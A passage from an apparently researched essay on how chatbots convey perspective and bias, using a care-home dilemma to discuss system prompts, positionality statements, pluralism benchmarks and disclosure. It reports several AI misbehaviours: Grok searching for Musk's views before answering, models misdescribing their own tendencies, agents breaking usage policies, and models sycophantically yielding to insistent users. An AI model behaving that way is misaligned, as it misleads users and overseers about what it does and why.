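Unlike the deliberative polls, the chats didn't bring people closer together. The average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but was practically unchanged after the chats (up by 0.03). The overall spread of opinion widened slightly after the chats, although the difference from the travel group could have been due to chance.

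Average opinion can shift by the same amount in two groups even when the spread of opinion differs. Suppose four people rate a proposal 2, 4, 6 and 8, an average of 5. After a deliberative poll, they rate it 4, 5, 6 and 7, an average of 5.5. If they talk to a chatbot instead, they rate it 2, 4, 7 and 9, which is also an average of 5.5, but they are further apart than when they started. People in a deliberative poll have to listen to somebody who disagrees with them, while people using a chatbot talk only to the model.

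Hewitt and colleagues warn that matching results don't prove that people changed their minds for similar reasons, and they don't want developers to train models towards the benchmark. Deliberative polls still involve some choice of sides and centre, since the organisers pick the proposals and experts and decide which briefing materials are balanced, but participants can object to those choices in front of people from the other side.

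The polls also take a lot of work, and their results go out of date. Americans who discussed tax reform in 2019 might come to different conclusions now. Spain could hold a poll on whether the state should pay people who look after their parents at home, and developers could compare their models' influence with the result. This would help the two sisters less, because they disagree about their own mother rather than a policy.

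## Stating the perspective behind an answer

A company that can't make its chatbot's answer about care homes neutral can still tell people what the answer is based on. It could describe how it made the system, publish its instructions to the system, or have the chatbot state the assumptions behind each answer. Maria in Madrid might learn from a description of the training data that much of it came from American websites, and from the instructions that the chatbot has to keep its answers short. But she would learn that the "$250,000" limit doesn't apply to her only if the answer itself included a few words naming the United States.

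### Describing how people made the system

In 2018 Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed that anyone who releases a collection of text for training language software publish a data statement with it. The statement would explain why they chose the texts, which varieties of a language the texts contain, and who wrote and labelled them. A year later Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a short document on what a model is for and how well it works for different groups of people. Both ideas suited models that did a single job, such as spotting abusive comments, and collections small enough for their makers to know well. When a model has learned from a large part of the web, nobody can say who wrote the texts except in very general terms.

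In 2025 Conti and Seele proposed borrowing the positionality statement from social research. A sociologist who studies care homes might write that she worked in one for ten years and that her father died there, so that readers can consider what she may have noticed or missed. Conti and Seele want programmers to similarly set out their assumptions and political biases. Murray-Rust and colleagues explain that the resulting "AI Positionality Statement" would tell users about "residual and inherited biases that may skew algorithmic outputs". According to a summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, an older version of the idea, "model positionality", covers the society where people use a model as well as the one where it was built.

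The sociologist's statement is useful because the person who wrote it also did the research. A chatbot's programmers may have had less influence on the care-home answer than the raters did, and they can only report the biases they know about. A better statement would include how the model behaves. Here is an invented example: "Most of the training text is in English. Almost none of our raters were over 65. In tests, the model accepted care homes more often in English than in Spanish." A Spanish speaker could use the last sentence, which comes from measurement rather than from people reflecting on their own backgrounds.

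*Exploring Positionality in HCI*, a 2025 study with 75 researchers in human-computer interaction, found that researchers often treat positionality statements as a box-ticking exercise and seldom discuss how their position influenced the research. It also warns about the statements' effect on people with marginalised identities. A gay researcher who has to come out in print, for example, takes a risk that most of her colleagues don't. Chatbot companies could easily end up with a similar standard paragraph saying that the model "reflects its training data", which wouldn't help anyone because it is true of every model.

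### Publishing the instructions

Readers can usually learn more about an answer from a company's written principles and system prompt than from a list of the model's training data. *Living constitutions* (2026) compares the positions behind Anthropic's first and current constitutions for Claude. The first relied on a fixed collection of authoritative sources and took the position of researchers directing an AI judge. In the current one, Claude's creators address Claude directly and give an argument for every value or rule. Its main author is the philosopher Amanda Askell, so readers know whose reasoning it is. This attribution doesn't extend to Claude's individual answers. A daughter who read the whole document still wouldn't know why Claude had told her that a care home was not wrong in itself.

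System prompts can change an answer much more directly. In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) told six commercial models which of 50 groups the user belonged to, then asked for descriptions of all 50. They put this information in either the system prompt or the user's message. When the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that centrists "serve to maintain the status quo". When it identified the user as a nationalist, the model wrote that centrists often "lack the courage and conviction" to stand up for the nation. When the users identified themselves, both got much the same bland description of centrists as middle-class people who take ideas from both sides.

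The models also ranked people who needed help. Gemini 1.5 Pro put four organ transplant cases in a different order when the information that the user was Black came from the system prompt rather than the user. It also switched to a crude imitation of Black American speech.

Some of this difference may come from the wording rather than from where the information was placed. The system prompt also included an instruction to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity", whereas the user's message contained only "I am" and the name of the group. Still, the experiment shows how much an operator can change a model's answers with two sentences that users never see. A care home company could tell its chatbot to reassure worried families, who would have no way of knowing why its answers were so gentle.

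Many users want to see such instructions. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) reports a survey of 109 people, in which 68% definitely wanted some transparency about system prompts and another 21% wanted it in certain situations. One participant worried about advice that is "incorrect or illegal based on the place it is asked", which is close to Maria's problem. Only 27% wanted the full prompt, and 23% preferred a summary. Most (73%) also accepted that publishing prompts might create security risks.

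In this group, 88% already knew or suspected that system prompts existed, so the figures may not hold for chatbot users in general. Because the company would write the summary, it could also leave out the line about reassuring families.

A published prompt also needs a date. Neumann, Pi and Singh reproduce several changes that xAI made to the "Ask Grok" prompt in one week of July 2025. On 9 July, xAI deleted a line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On 12 July it added a similar line, and on 15 July it removed a passage that allowed vulgarity. Someone who read the prompt on 10 July and used Grok on 13 July would not have known about the new line.

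### Grok and Elon Musk's posts

xAI released Grok 4 during the same week. Users soon noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before it answered a contested question, and the Associated Press and other news organisations reported this. The programmer Simon Willison asked it whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and demanded a one-word answer. The reasoning that Grok displayed while it worked showed a search of X for Musk's posts on the subject. It then answered "Israel". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, instead of whom "you" support, Grok searched more widely and wrote a long comparison.

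Willison found no instruction to consult Musk in the system prompt. On 15 July xAI wrote on X that, when asked what it thought, Grok reasoned that it was an AI without opinions but also xAI's product. According to the company, Grok then searched for what xAI or Musk had said in order to align itself with the company. Neumann and colleagues' paper reports that xAI added a line to the prompt that day telling Grok to rely on "independent analysis" and not on the stated beliefs of "past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI".

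A model card or a published prompt would not have included this behavior because, according to xAI, nobody had asked for it. The displayed searches revealed it, while someone who saw only the word "Israel" would have had no particular reason to think of Musk. The searches were also better evidence than anything Grok might have written about its own politics, because they recorded something the system had done.

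After the fix, the source of Grok's perspective was harder to see than before. The new line also told Grok to give "your own reasoned perspective" if anyone asked about its preferences. A perspective Grok picked up in training still has a source, but there may be no search to show users what it is.

### A sentence in the answer itself

For a factual question, a statement of the assumption can be as short as "In the United States". The care-home question needs more. In its original form, the reply might run: "It isn't wrong in itself. It depends on your mother's safety and wishes, and on how much the family can manage." A version that names its main value assumption could read:

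"I don't think it's wrong in itself, but I'm assuming that children may weigh their own health, work and marriage against a parent's need for care. If you believe you owe your mother care at home however hard that is for you, you'll probably disagree. On my assumption, whether it's right depends on her safety and wishes, and on how much the person who would look after her can manage."

A daughter who believes in a strict duty can now see where she and the chatbot disagree. The new version also replaces "the family" with the person who would do the work. But it has 66 words instead of 21, and the advice she can use comes last. If she is reading it in a hospital corridor, she may well take "whatever it costs you" as an accusation.

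A shorter version could put the assumption in a condition: "If children may weigh their own lives against a parent's care, it isn't wrong in itself." That adds only eleven words to the original first sentence. It also shows why values are harder to state than countries. Maria knows where her bank is, so she can tell whether "in the United States" applies to her. The daughter may not know whether the condition is true, and may have been asking exactly that.

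The longer version still assumes, without saying so, that the home is decent, that somebody can pay for it, and that the mother's wishes matter but don't settle the question. Garfinkel's students found that they could never finish spelling out what an ordinary remark takes for granted, and a chatbot that tried would make its answer hard to find. A reasonable rule would be to state an assumption only if dropping it would change the answer and a fair number of users would drop it. The duty to care for a parent at home meets both conditions. The decency of the home doesn't, because hardly anyone who asks the question has a squalid one in mind.

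### Systems that declare a perspective

Some systems start from a stated position, so they have less to explain in each answer. Murray-Rust and colleagues mention the language models of Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand. In 2018 it asked Māori speakers to record themselves reading phrases aloud, and about 2,500 people gave it more than 300 hours of speech in ten days. It used the recordings to build software that transcribes Māori, and it has kept control of the recordings so that Māori people benefit. Its stated position is mostly about who owns the language data and what it is for. Transcription software doesn't have to take a position on the subject of a recording, such as whether care homes are wrong.

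Magisterium AI, a chatbot from a company called Longbeard, does have to answer such questions. It answers from Catholic Church documents and cites them. A user who asks about care homes knows beforehand that the reply will start from Catholic teaching, and an atheist knows to make allowances for that. The teaching still needs interpretation. The Catechism says that grown children must give their parents material and moral support in old age "as much as they can", which leaves open whether a daughter with two jobs has done enough.

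Stating a perspective can also give an answer more authority. The Church's magisterium is its teaching office, and a devout user may trust a product with that name more than a company's software deserves. The language model that writes the answers was trained on far more than Church documents.

A chatbot that imitated the actress and inventor Hedy Lamarr, exhibited in Bergen in 2024, illustrates how a general-purpose model can override the perspective it is supposed to speak from. Its maker gave GPT-4o mini 64 instructions about Lamarr's life, but no archive to draw on. One instruction told it to mention that her parents had opposed her first marriage because of her husband's links to Mussolini and Hitler. When visitors asked about Lamarr, it said only that she had escaped a difficult marriage. It kept much of an AI assistant's usual tact, avoiding Nazism and her Jewish ancestry unless a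 visitor asked very precisely. It also got the date of one of her films wrong, although the right date was in its instructions.

### Whether the descriptions are true

A false description of a chatbot's perspective could be worse than none, because people would correct for the wrong thing. The simplest way to get a description is to ask the chatbot, but recent experiments suggest that its account of itself is nearly worthless.

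Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models to predict their own behaviour and compared the predictions with what the models did. One test measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user pushed back, in subjects from law to physics. Llama 3.3 predicted a rate of 0% in every subject. Across nine sets of tests, the correlation between such predictions and the models' behaviour was 0.04, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

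Showing the models the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24. But when the researchers showed them the same questions and asked how "capable AI agents in general" would behave, the answers predicted each model's own behaviour about as well (0.28). The average of other models' predictions about themselves did slightly better (0.35). The models' predictions therefore seem to reflect something about how AI assistants behave, but hardly anything about how they differ from one another. The models also predicted less harmful behaviour when asked about "you" than when asked about AI agents in general. Larger models were no better at identifying their own tendencies.

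A model can also describe itself consistently and still be wrong. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, gave 25 models a questionnaire about habits such as adding disclaimers or refusing requests, and had 151 people rate samples of the models' replies. The average correlation between the models' answers and the people's ratings was 0.09. The highest was 0.40, for wordiness, though with only 25 models even that could be chance. Raters saw stable differences in caution between models, but the models' own accounts didn't match them at all. For instance, Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded.

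On one trait, how well a model adapts to the user and engages with the request, the models' self-descriptions agreed much better with ratings by other AI models (0.53) than with ratings by people (0.18). The difference was barely statistically significant. If it is real, a company that used one model to check another's self-description could get a reassuring result that human readers wouldn't agree with.

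Neither study asked models about their moral views, so a chatbot might conceivably report its opinion of care homes more accurately than its own caution, but it would be unwise to count on that. Anthropic's early hope that Claude would be honest about its leanings therefore depends on somebody first measuring those leanings and training Claude to report the results. Even then, the report may not stay accurate. When Blandfort and Pawar trained models on records of the models' own behaviour, the models got better at predicting the recorded behaviour, but the training also changed how they behaved.

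Statements about a single answer are safer, because the user can compare them with the text. If the AI says its answer assumes that children may weigh their own lives against a parent's care, she can check the rest of the answer for that assumption. To check "I try to be balanced about family questions", she would have to ask dozens of such questions.

Companies' published rules are a better guide to their models' behavior than the models' own accounts, but they are not a reliable one. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4.1 to write questions testing each published rule, then had each company's models judge whether answers from that company's models followed it. Anthropic's models followed Anthropic's rules 82% of the time, and OpenAI's models followed OpenAI's 76% of the time. Google's models scored 64%, but the rules they were tested on came from a 2022 paper about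 Sparrow, an earlier research chatbot, so the score is weak evidence of whether Gemini does what Google promises.

These percentages are rough. The researchers deliberately included questions likely to draw bad answers, and the judges could be very literal. They marked models down for explaining how to do CPR, because OpenAI's rule on imminent harm asks for a disclaimer and generic advice. The models are also more than a year old. *Frontier agents don’t comply with standards, even when instructed to* more recently tested AI agents in situations where they could break the law, and found that every model did things its maker's usage policy forbids, at rates from 2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 79% for Grok 4.3. A published policy could therefore describe one company's model fairly well and another's very badly.

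Outsiders can't always tell which version of the rules to check a model against. According to *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026), OpenAI updates its Model Spec and its models on separate schedules, and it is unknown which version shaped a given model. OpenAI also says its models' behaviour may depart from the spec.

### Whether people allow for what they learn

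Even a true description is only useful if people take it into account. The least informative kind is a label identifying the text as machine-written. In 2025 Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed about 1,600 Americans a message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. An AI model had written every message, but some participants saw theirs labeled as written by AI, some saw it labeled as written by a human expert, and the rest saw no label. The messages moved opinions by nearly ten percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference to that effect. This may be reasonable, since the quality of an argument doesn't depend on whether a machine or a person wrote it. But people couldn't tell from the label which way the message might lean.

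Warnings about bias have had mixed results. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, in which 2,582 people wrote about social issues while an AI suggested one-sided ways to finish their sentences. The topics included the death penalty and whether felons should vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Participants' opinions moved towards the AI's side by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, and most of them didn't notice the bias, according to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. Some participants were warned before they wrote and others got an explanation afterwards, but Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that neither helped.

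A warning did make a model less persuasive in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, an experiment in which the model tried to talk 2,144 people out of misconceptions. Participants who had read that the model was politically biased in a particular direction changed their minds less than those who had read no warning and those whose warning didn't say which way the bias went.

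The two studies differ in several ways, so it is hard to say why only one warning worked. Naming the direction of the bias may have helped, because it gave people something definite to resist. People may also find it easier to resist a chatbot's argument than words already in their own essay. In the Williams-Ceci experiments, the suggestions had more influence when people wrote with them than when they read the same points as ordinary text.

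But the second group resisted a correction, so the warning left them with more of their misconceptions. That is a poor result if the model was right. A disclosure can make people trust a source less without helping them tell when it is wrong.

Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*. They had 149 people in India and the United States write short texts, such as a description of their favourite food, with suggestions from GPT-4o. Some of them first saw a chart of the AI's "values", such as the importance it gave to family, work and religion. The table shows how much of the final text came from the AI.

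| What participants saw before writing | India | United States |
|---|---|---|
| No chart | 51% | 22% |
| The AI's values | 36% | 11% |
| The AI's values, after a survey of their own | 41% | 20% |
| The AI's values next to their own | 38% | 18% |

All three groups with a chart used less of the AI's text than the group without one, by about 20% on average. Only the group that saw the chart without first thinking about their own values differed significantly. Even that result is weaker than it looks, because the analysis seems to have treated each person's two texts as the work of different people. The side-by-side comparison did not work best, contrary to what Gao and colleagues had expected.

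The chart was also an untested description of the AI. The researchers made it from GPT-4o's answers to 15 survey questions, and when they checked the suggestions participants saw, most had nothing to do with the values in the chart. Participants therefore seem to have reacted to the idea that the AI had values at all. That reaction may help someone write about her grandmother's cooking in her own words, as she should. It would be less helpful if a chart about religion and family made Maria doubt a correct figure for her savings.

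Disclosure can change the adviser's behaviour as well. In 2005 Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people guess the value of the coins in a jar they could see only from a distance, with help from advisers who could look at it closely. Some of the advisers earned more if the guess was too high. These advisers suggested about $20 on average when the guessers didn't know about this incentive, and about $24 when they did. Disclosure apparently made the advisers feel freer to exaggerate. The guessers made some allowance for this, but not enough, and their average guess rose from about $17 to about $18.

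Disclosure could ease the consciences of the people who run a language model, though the model itself has none. A care-home company that puts "this assistant may favour our services" at the bottom of the screen might feel entitled to make its chatbot pushier.

The guessers in that experiment also had to guess how much to subtract from the advice, because they knew which way it was biased but not by how much. A general warning leaves readers with the same problem. If Maria were told "This model may have an American bias," she wouldn't know how much to subtract from $250,000. If the answer named the country instead, she wouldn't have to guess at a correction.

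## Showing several perspectives in an answer

A chatbot that states the assumption behind its answer about care homes still gives only one answer. A daughter who rejects that assumption learns that she disagrees with the chatbot, but not how other people have answered the question. The chatbot could instead give several answers and say who holds each one.

Taylor Sorensen and colleagues supplied the usual vocabulary for this in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024). A model shows Overton pluralism if it answers a contested question with the whole range of reasonable positions on it. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views that a society finds acceptable at a given time. A model shows steerable pluralism if it can answer faithfully from a particular perspective when someone asks it to. The daughter could ask for the main views on care homes, or she could ask what a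 Confucian would tell her. (In a third kind, a model's answers match the share of a population that holds each view, which is what the opinion-survey measures test.)

### Coverage and validity

An answer that lists several positions can leave out some that people hold, and it can include some that nobody holds. Wu and Bodhwani therefore pair two measures:

Coverage = positions in the answer that people hold ÷ all the positions people hold

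Validity = positions in the answer that people hold ÷ all the positions in the answer

Suppose interviews show that people hold five positions on care homes:

1. Children owe a parent care at home, whatever it costs them.
2. The parent's own wishes should decide.
3. The safest place is the right one.
4. Nobody should have to give up a job or a marriage to provide care.
5. A home is fine as long as the family keeps visiting.

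A chatbot gives the first three of the five positions people hold and adds that every parent should move into a home at eighty, a position nobody holds. Its coverage, the share of people's positions that it includes, is 3/5. Its validity, the share of its positions that people hold, is 3/4.

Either measure is easy to satisfy alone. An answer with fifty positions would probably cover all five, and an answer with only the most popular one would have a perfect validity of 1. Repetition can also raise validity without improving the answer. If the chatbot restated the second position in other words and nobody noticed, the answer's validity would rise to 4/5.

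Models are prone to this sort of padding. *PERSPECTRA* (2026), a test built from online debates on Kialo and Reddit, found that models overestimate how many viewpoints a discussion contains and misread concessions. A model could easily count two views of care homes in "Care homes can be lonely, but my mother's probably saved her life", though the writer has only one.

### How much of the range models cover

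*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured coverage by asking people whether they could find their own view in a model's answer. The sample of 1,208 Americans matched the population on age, gender, ethnicity and party. The test, OvertonBench, has 60 questions, 15 political and 45 about values and everyday life. One is "Should children look after parents in their old age?"

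Each participant took three questions. For each one, they wrote their own opinion, rated from 1 to 5 how well eight models' answers represented it, and voted on at least ten statements by other participants. A program then grouped people who had voted alike, and the researchers treated each group as a viewpoint. An answer counted as covering a viewpoint if that group's average rating for it was at least 4.

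Average coverage, adjusted for question difficulty, ranged from 0.350 for Gemma 3 to 0.417 for DeepSeek V3. Coverage was still only 0.687 when a viewpoint counted as covered if any of the eight answers included it. Seven of the eight models covered none of the six viewpoints on gun control.

These scores are a little stricter than they look, because the basic score gives a viewpoint held by one person the same weight as the majority's. About 60 people answered each question, and the program found as many as 19 viewpoints on one of them. On diversity programmes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered one of four viewpoints, and only one participant (1.7%) held it.

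Weighting each viewpoint by the number of people who held it raised the average score to 0.48. But answers that satisfied only the largest group on each question would have scored 0.524, and only DeepSeek V3 beat that. The models therefore often failed to satisfy even the people with the most common view. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that large groups may rate answers less consistently, which would make an average rating of 4 harder to reach.

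They also compared coverage with neutrality for seven of the models on the 15 political questions, using ratings of political slant from Andrew Hall and his co-authors' study of users' impressions. Models with higher coverage tended to seem less neutral (a correlation of −0.41), but with only seven models, this could easily be chance. OpenAI's o4-mini had the highest coverage on these questions and ranked second for slant in Hall's study.

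The two goals are still likely to conflict somewhat. On gun control, about 61% of participants wanted stricter laws, while about 5% held a mixed position that accepted regulation but affirmed the right to own guns. An answer that recommended the mixed position might seem neutral to both parties, yet it would represent only that 5% and leave out anyone who wanted stricter laws or none. An answer that made the strongest case for each position would represent more people, but a reader who mainly noticed the paragraph she disliked might call it biased.

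### Training a model to cover more

The simplest way to get more positions is to ask for them, but this helps only modestly. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) tested a small open model, Qwen3-8B, with and without an explicit request for several perspectives. A program that checks whether one text implies another scored how well the answers matched a reference list of positions. The request raised the model's average score from 21.0 to 27.3 out of 100.

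They then trained the model to cover more positions without being asked. During training, it wrote a list in which each entry named and explained a perspective, followed by a summary for the user. A second program matched each entry with at most one position on the reference list, so two versions of the same point couldn't both count. The reward was up to 1.5 for coverage, up to 0.3 for keeping entries distinct, and a small amount for following the format.

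The trained model averaged 47.2, ahead of the much larger GPT-5.4, which scored 39.2 with an explicit request. GPT-5.4 was slightly ahead on a version of OvertonBench that replaced the human raters with another model, covering 0.441 of the viewpoints compared with 0.428 for the trained model. This was still a large gain for the small model, which had scored 0.337 with only a request.

The reference list is the weak point. A language model wrote the positions, and people then reviewed them. Fu and colleagues accept that the list may favour the values of majority groups. The second model gets no credit for a position that the first model did not list, however many people hold it.

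### Where raters' judgements come from

Training a model on real people's judgements also loses information. Fine-tuning data usually records which reply a rater preferred, but not the reason or anything about the rater's life that might explain the preference. *Label from Somewhere* (Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues, 2026) tries "reflexive annotating", in which raters say which parts of their background shaped each judgement.

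Thirty crowd workers first noted their ethnicity, gender and any disability, and how these had affected their lives. They then rated the fairness of two advertisement texts, one for a secretary job and one for a skin product. Finally, they highlighted the passages that mattered to them, linked each passage to parts of their identity and explained the link. Five later gave interviews of about an hour.

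The part of a person's background that mattered depended on the text. One Black woman connected her judgement of the job advertisement with her gender and her judgement of the skin product with her ethnicity. A one-time demographic form would not have shown this. Another worker first called the job advertisement "very fair", then noticed that its demand for native English speakers would exclude bilingual people who speak English perfectly. Several workers also named experiences, such as disability, that they couldn't judge from their own lives.

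The labels weren't always reliable. One worker wrote mostly about people on low incomes but attached "gender" to the passage.

The task was also hard on some people. One man found it emotional to remember how he had tried to fit in as a child, and a white woman felt guilty about advantages she had had. Others gave answers as short as "Women", which Arzberger and colleagues interpret as a way of withdrawing from the task. The work on two short texts took 32 minutes on average and paid £9 an hour. Everyone did the reflexive version, so the study can't show how much the reflection changed the ratings.

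For the care-home question, a rater who preferred the gentle reply might add that she had nursed her father for six years. If the developer found that hardly any of the other raters had looked after a parent, it would know to recruit more people who had. But the developer would be asking raters to reveal a lot about themselves for little money.

A developer who knows the raters' backgrounds must still decide how much each rater should count. Ordinary training often settles disagreements by taking the majority's label. Jury learning, which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, requires the designer to choose openly. Software learns to predict how each rater would label a new item, and the designer picks a panel of these simulated raters to decide. To filter abusive comments, a website for people who look after relatives could fill half the panel with carers and give dissenters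 extra weight. The designer still chooses, but others can see the choice and argue with it. The method needs labels paired with information about the people who made them, which is expensive to collect. The simulated jurors also vote without talking to one another.

### Simulated speakers

In *Plurals*, Ashkinaze, Fry and colleagues (2024) propose using many viewpoints and reject the aim of an unbiased "view from nowhere". Their programming library, also called Plurals, lets simulated people talk before they answer. Programmers could build an ordinary chat screen on top of it.

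The program first draws a real respondent from the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey, and writes that person's demographics and political views into a prompt. A language model then answers in that role. The programmer decides who sees whose replies by having the simulated speakers answer separately, one after another, or in a debate. The programmer can also instruct them to argue from reasons or draw on personal stories. Another model can act as moderator and summarise what they wrote.

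For the care-home question, a screen could show three speakers in columns, perhaps a retired farmer, a nurse with two children and a student, each with a short profile above the reply. A user would immediately see that the speakers disagree and what each cares about. If the moderator merged the three replies into one paragraph, the result would again be a single impersonal voice.

In three randomised experiments, Ashkinaze and colleagues had a model simulate focus groups of liberals or conservatives to develop texts, then showed the texts to real members of those groups. In 75% of trials, they preferred these texts to ones the model had written directly. This is good evidence that the method produces appealing text, but much weaker evidence that the simulated speakers hold the opinions of the people they imitate, since a text can appeal to people without expressing their opinions.

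### False balance, gatekeepers, stereotypes and length

Presenting a range of positions misleads people when the evidence has settled the question, as it has on whether the measles vaccine causes autism. OvertonBench avoids this problem by leaving out questions that people can answer by recalling facts.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues quote the usual definition of a reasonable position from Sorensen's paper, which accepts a position if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. The second condition would admit any popular mistake, so it would be safer to let popularity count only on matters of value. Many questions mix facts and values, so an answer about care homes should give the facts once, such as how often residents fall compared with people at home, and then the positions. Maria's question about her savings has one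 right answer, so it doesn't need a range of positions.

Somebody also has to decide which positions are reasonable. Wu and Bodhwani point out that any reference list depends on who proposed the positions and who judged them defensible. OvertonBench used only people in the United States. A Chinese sample might include positions on filial duty that few Americans hold, and an American sample from 1800 would probably have left out votes for women. No sampling method avoids this, but a chatbot can state whose views its answer covers, for example "the main positions in a 2026 survey of Spanish adults". A reader can then object to the choice of Spain or ask for another country. A chatbot with no survey to draw on should say so and leave out percentages.

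Another objection is that speakers such as the retired farmer are stereotypes. Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson argued in 2025 that language models tend to misportray social groups and flatten the differences within them. When a reply changes because the prompt names a group, Wu and Bodhwani insist on comparing it with what the group's members actually say, since the change alone may not show understanding. Suppose 60% of Spaniards over 65 think that a care home is not wrong. A model gives this answer 80% of the time by default and 30% of the time when it responds as an older Spaniard. The change is in the right direction but too large, so the gap from the real figure grows from 20 points to 30. Wu and Bodhwani also suggest testing questions on which groups agree, because a model whose answers differ by group there is relying on a stereotype.

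Naming a group in a prompt may teach a model very little about the group's opinions. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, tested four small models on survey questions where American groups differed. The models favoured a given group's most common answer 29.1% of the time by default, 30.2% when the prompt named the group, and 40.6% after training on the group's own survey answers. The comparison is uneven, because the training used thousands of examples and the prompt only one line.

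An interface can avoid some of the trouble by describing a position without attributing it to a type of person. For example, it can write "Some people think children owe a parent care at home", a view anyone might hold, instead of "A Chinese grandmother would say...", which attributes the view to millions of women who disagree with one another.

The last objection is that nobody wants to read all this. Chatbots already combine several considerations in one reply. Thom Lake, Eunsol Choi and Greg Durrett found in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that fine-tuned models write longer answers, each covering what the base model would spread across several. The original care-home reply likewise mentions safety, wishes and what the family can manage, but it blends them without mentioning that some people would reject one outright.

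An answer can include more positions without getting much longer. When Fu and colleagues removed the reward for distinct entries, their model padded its answers to raise its coverage, and the answers kept getting longer during training. With the reward, their length stabilized. A chatbot can also give each position one line and expand only the ones the user asks about.

### Answering from the user's own perspective

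A chatbot that knows what the daughter believes could start from her beliefs instead of presenting a range of perspectives. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts this as steerable pluralism aimed at a single user. Wu and Bodhwani treat it separately, because predicting one person's preferences doesn't show that a system represents disagreement among many people. Starting from the user's beliefs can still be useful, for example when a devout Catholic wants help applying her faith to her mother's situation and doesn't need four secular alternatives.

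The danger is that a chatbot will simply agree with its user. Suppose two sisters each tell it what they think about their mother, and it agrees with both. Both positions would be well represented across all its conversations, but neither sister would have seen the other's. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, call this "sycophantic consensus" and argue that it hides disagreement from the people who disagree. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) found the same tendency when it compared models' answers with real online discussions. The answers covered less of the range of views once the user had revealed a belief.

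Vishwarupe and colleagues say that a chatbot in a dispute about values should present a view as one among several, point out where the user's view conflicts with others, and change its own position only when it has a reason. Their score multiplies these three criteria together, so a reply that fails any one gets zero.

To test this, they wrote 198 short conversations in which a user expresses a contested view and then insists on it without offering any new argument. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved towards the user's view 73.2% of the time, and GPT-4o, tested on 100 of the conversations, did so 81.4% of the time. Independent coders judged that 18.4% of Claude's changes of position were for a good reason, 49.1% were simply giving in, and most of the rest were mixed. The average scores were 0.21 for Claude and 0.14 for GPT-4o, and both models did worst on personal and professional matters, which had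 no factual answer.

The numbers are rough. The users were fictional and unusually pushy, and both models are now old. Coders had to count unclear cases as giving in, which will have raised that figure. The user never offered a new argument, so a model could have a good reason to change its answer only if it came up with a new argument itself.

What counts as a good reason is also disputable, as Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge. If the daughter replies, "My grandmother died at home and my mother always said she wanted the same," a strict coder who accepts only published evidence would call any change of position capitulation, even though most people would see it as listening to her.

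Steering a model towards a group can make it more or less flattering. Zhao and colleagues measured seven kinds of flattery and agreement before and after training models on the opinions of 13 groups. The effects differed by group and went in both directions, and a model could become less accommodating in style while yielding more on substance. A single flattery score would have hidden much of this because the changes partly cancelled out.

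Training can also reduce flattery. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) tested its method on stories from a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. One test gave the model the same quarrel twice, told once from each side. A flattering model clears the narrator both times. The model trained with the new method did this least often of the models compared, and it did so without blaming everybody.

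A reasonable policy would be for the chatbot to answer from the user's perspective when she asks for it, and to add a line on what people who disagree would say. It should sometimes leave that line out. For example, a woman who has just signed the admission papers and wants comfort shouldn't have to read the case for filial duty again. The chatbot can be kind to her without claiming that nobody could object to her decision.

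### The care-home question with five positions

An answer that shows a range and says whose it is might read like this, with an invented survey:

> People disagree about this, and the facts alone don't settle it. In a 2026 survey of 1,200 adults in Spain, these were the main positions:
>
> - The parent's own wishes should decide (31%).
> - Children owe a parent care at home, whatever the sacrifice (22%).
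> - The safest place is the right one (19%).
> - Nobody should have to give up a job or a marriage to provide care (16%).
> - A home is fine as long as the family keeps visiting (9%).
>
> The survey left out people who live in care homes. If you tell me that one of these is close to what you believe, I'll start from there and also tell you what people who disagree would say.

If the five positions from the interviews are the right reference list, this answer scores 1 on both coverage and validity. At 116 words, it is more than five times as long as the original reply. It also gives no verdict, so a daughter who wanted advice has to ask again.

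The percentages could lead her to take the 31% as a vote for the right answer, but being common doesn't make a position correct. Without them, a view that one person in a hundred holds would look as widespread as the leading one. Putting the most popular position first can also make it seem correct, though any other order would favour some position too.

The positions also overlap. Someone can believe both that the parent's wishes matter most and that nobody should have to give up a job, and the hard cases are those where the two beliefs conflict. When the daughter writes back, the chatbot could ask which belief she would put first if her mother begged to stay at home. Her sister could answer the same question, and they would at least find out where they disagree.
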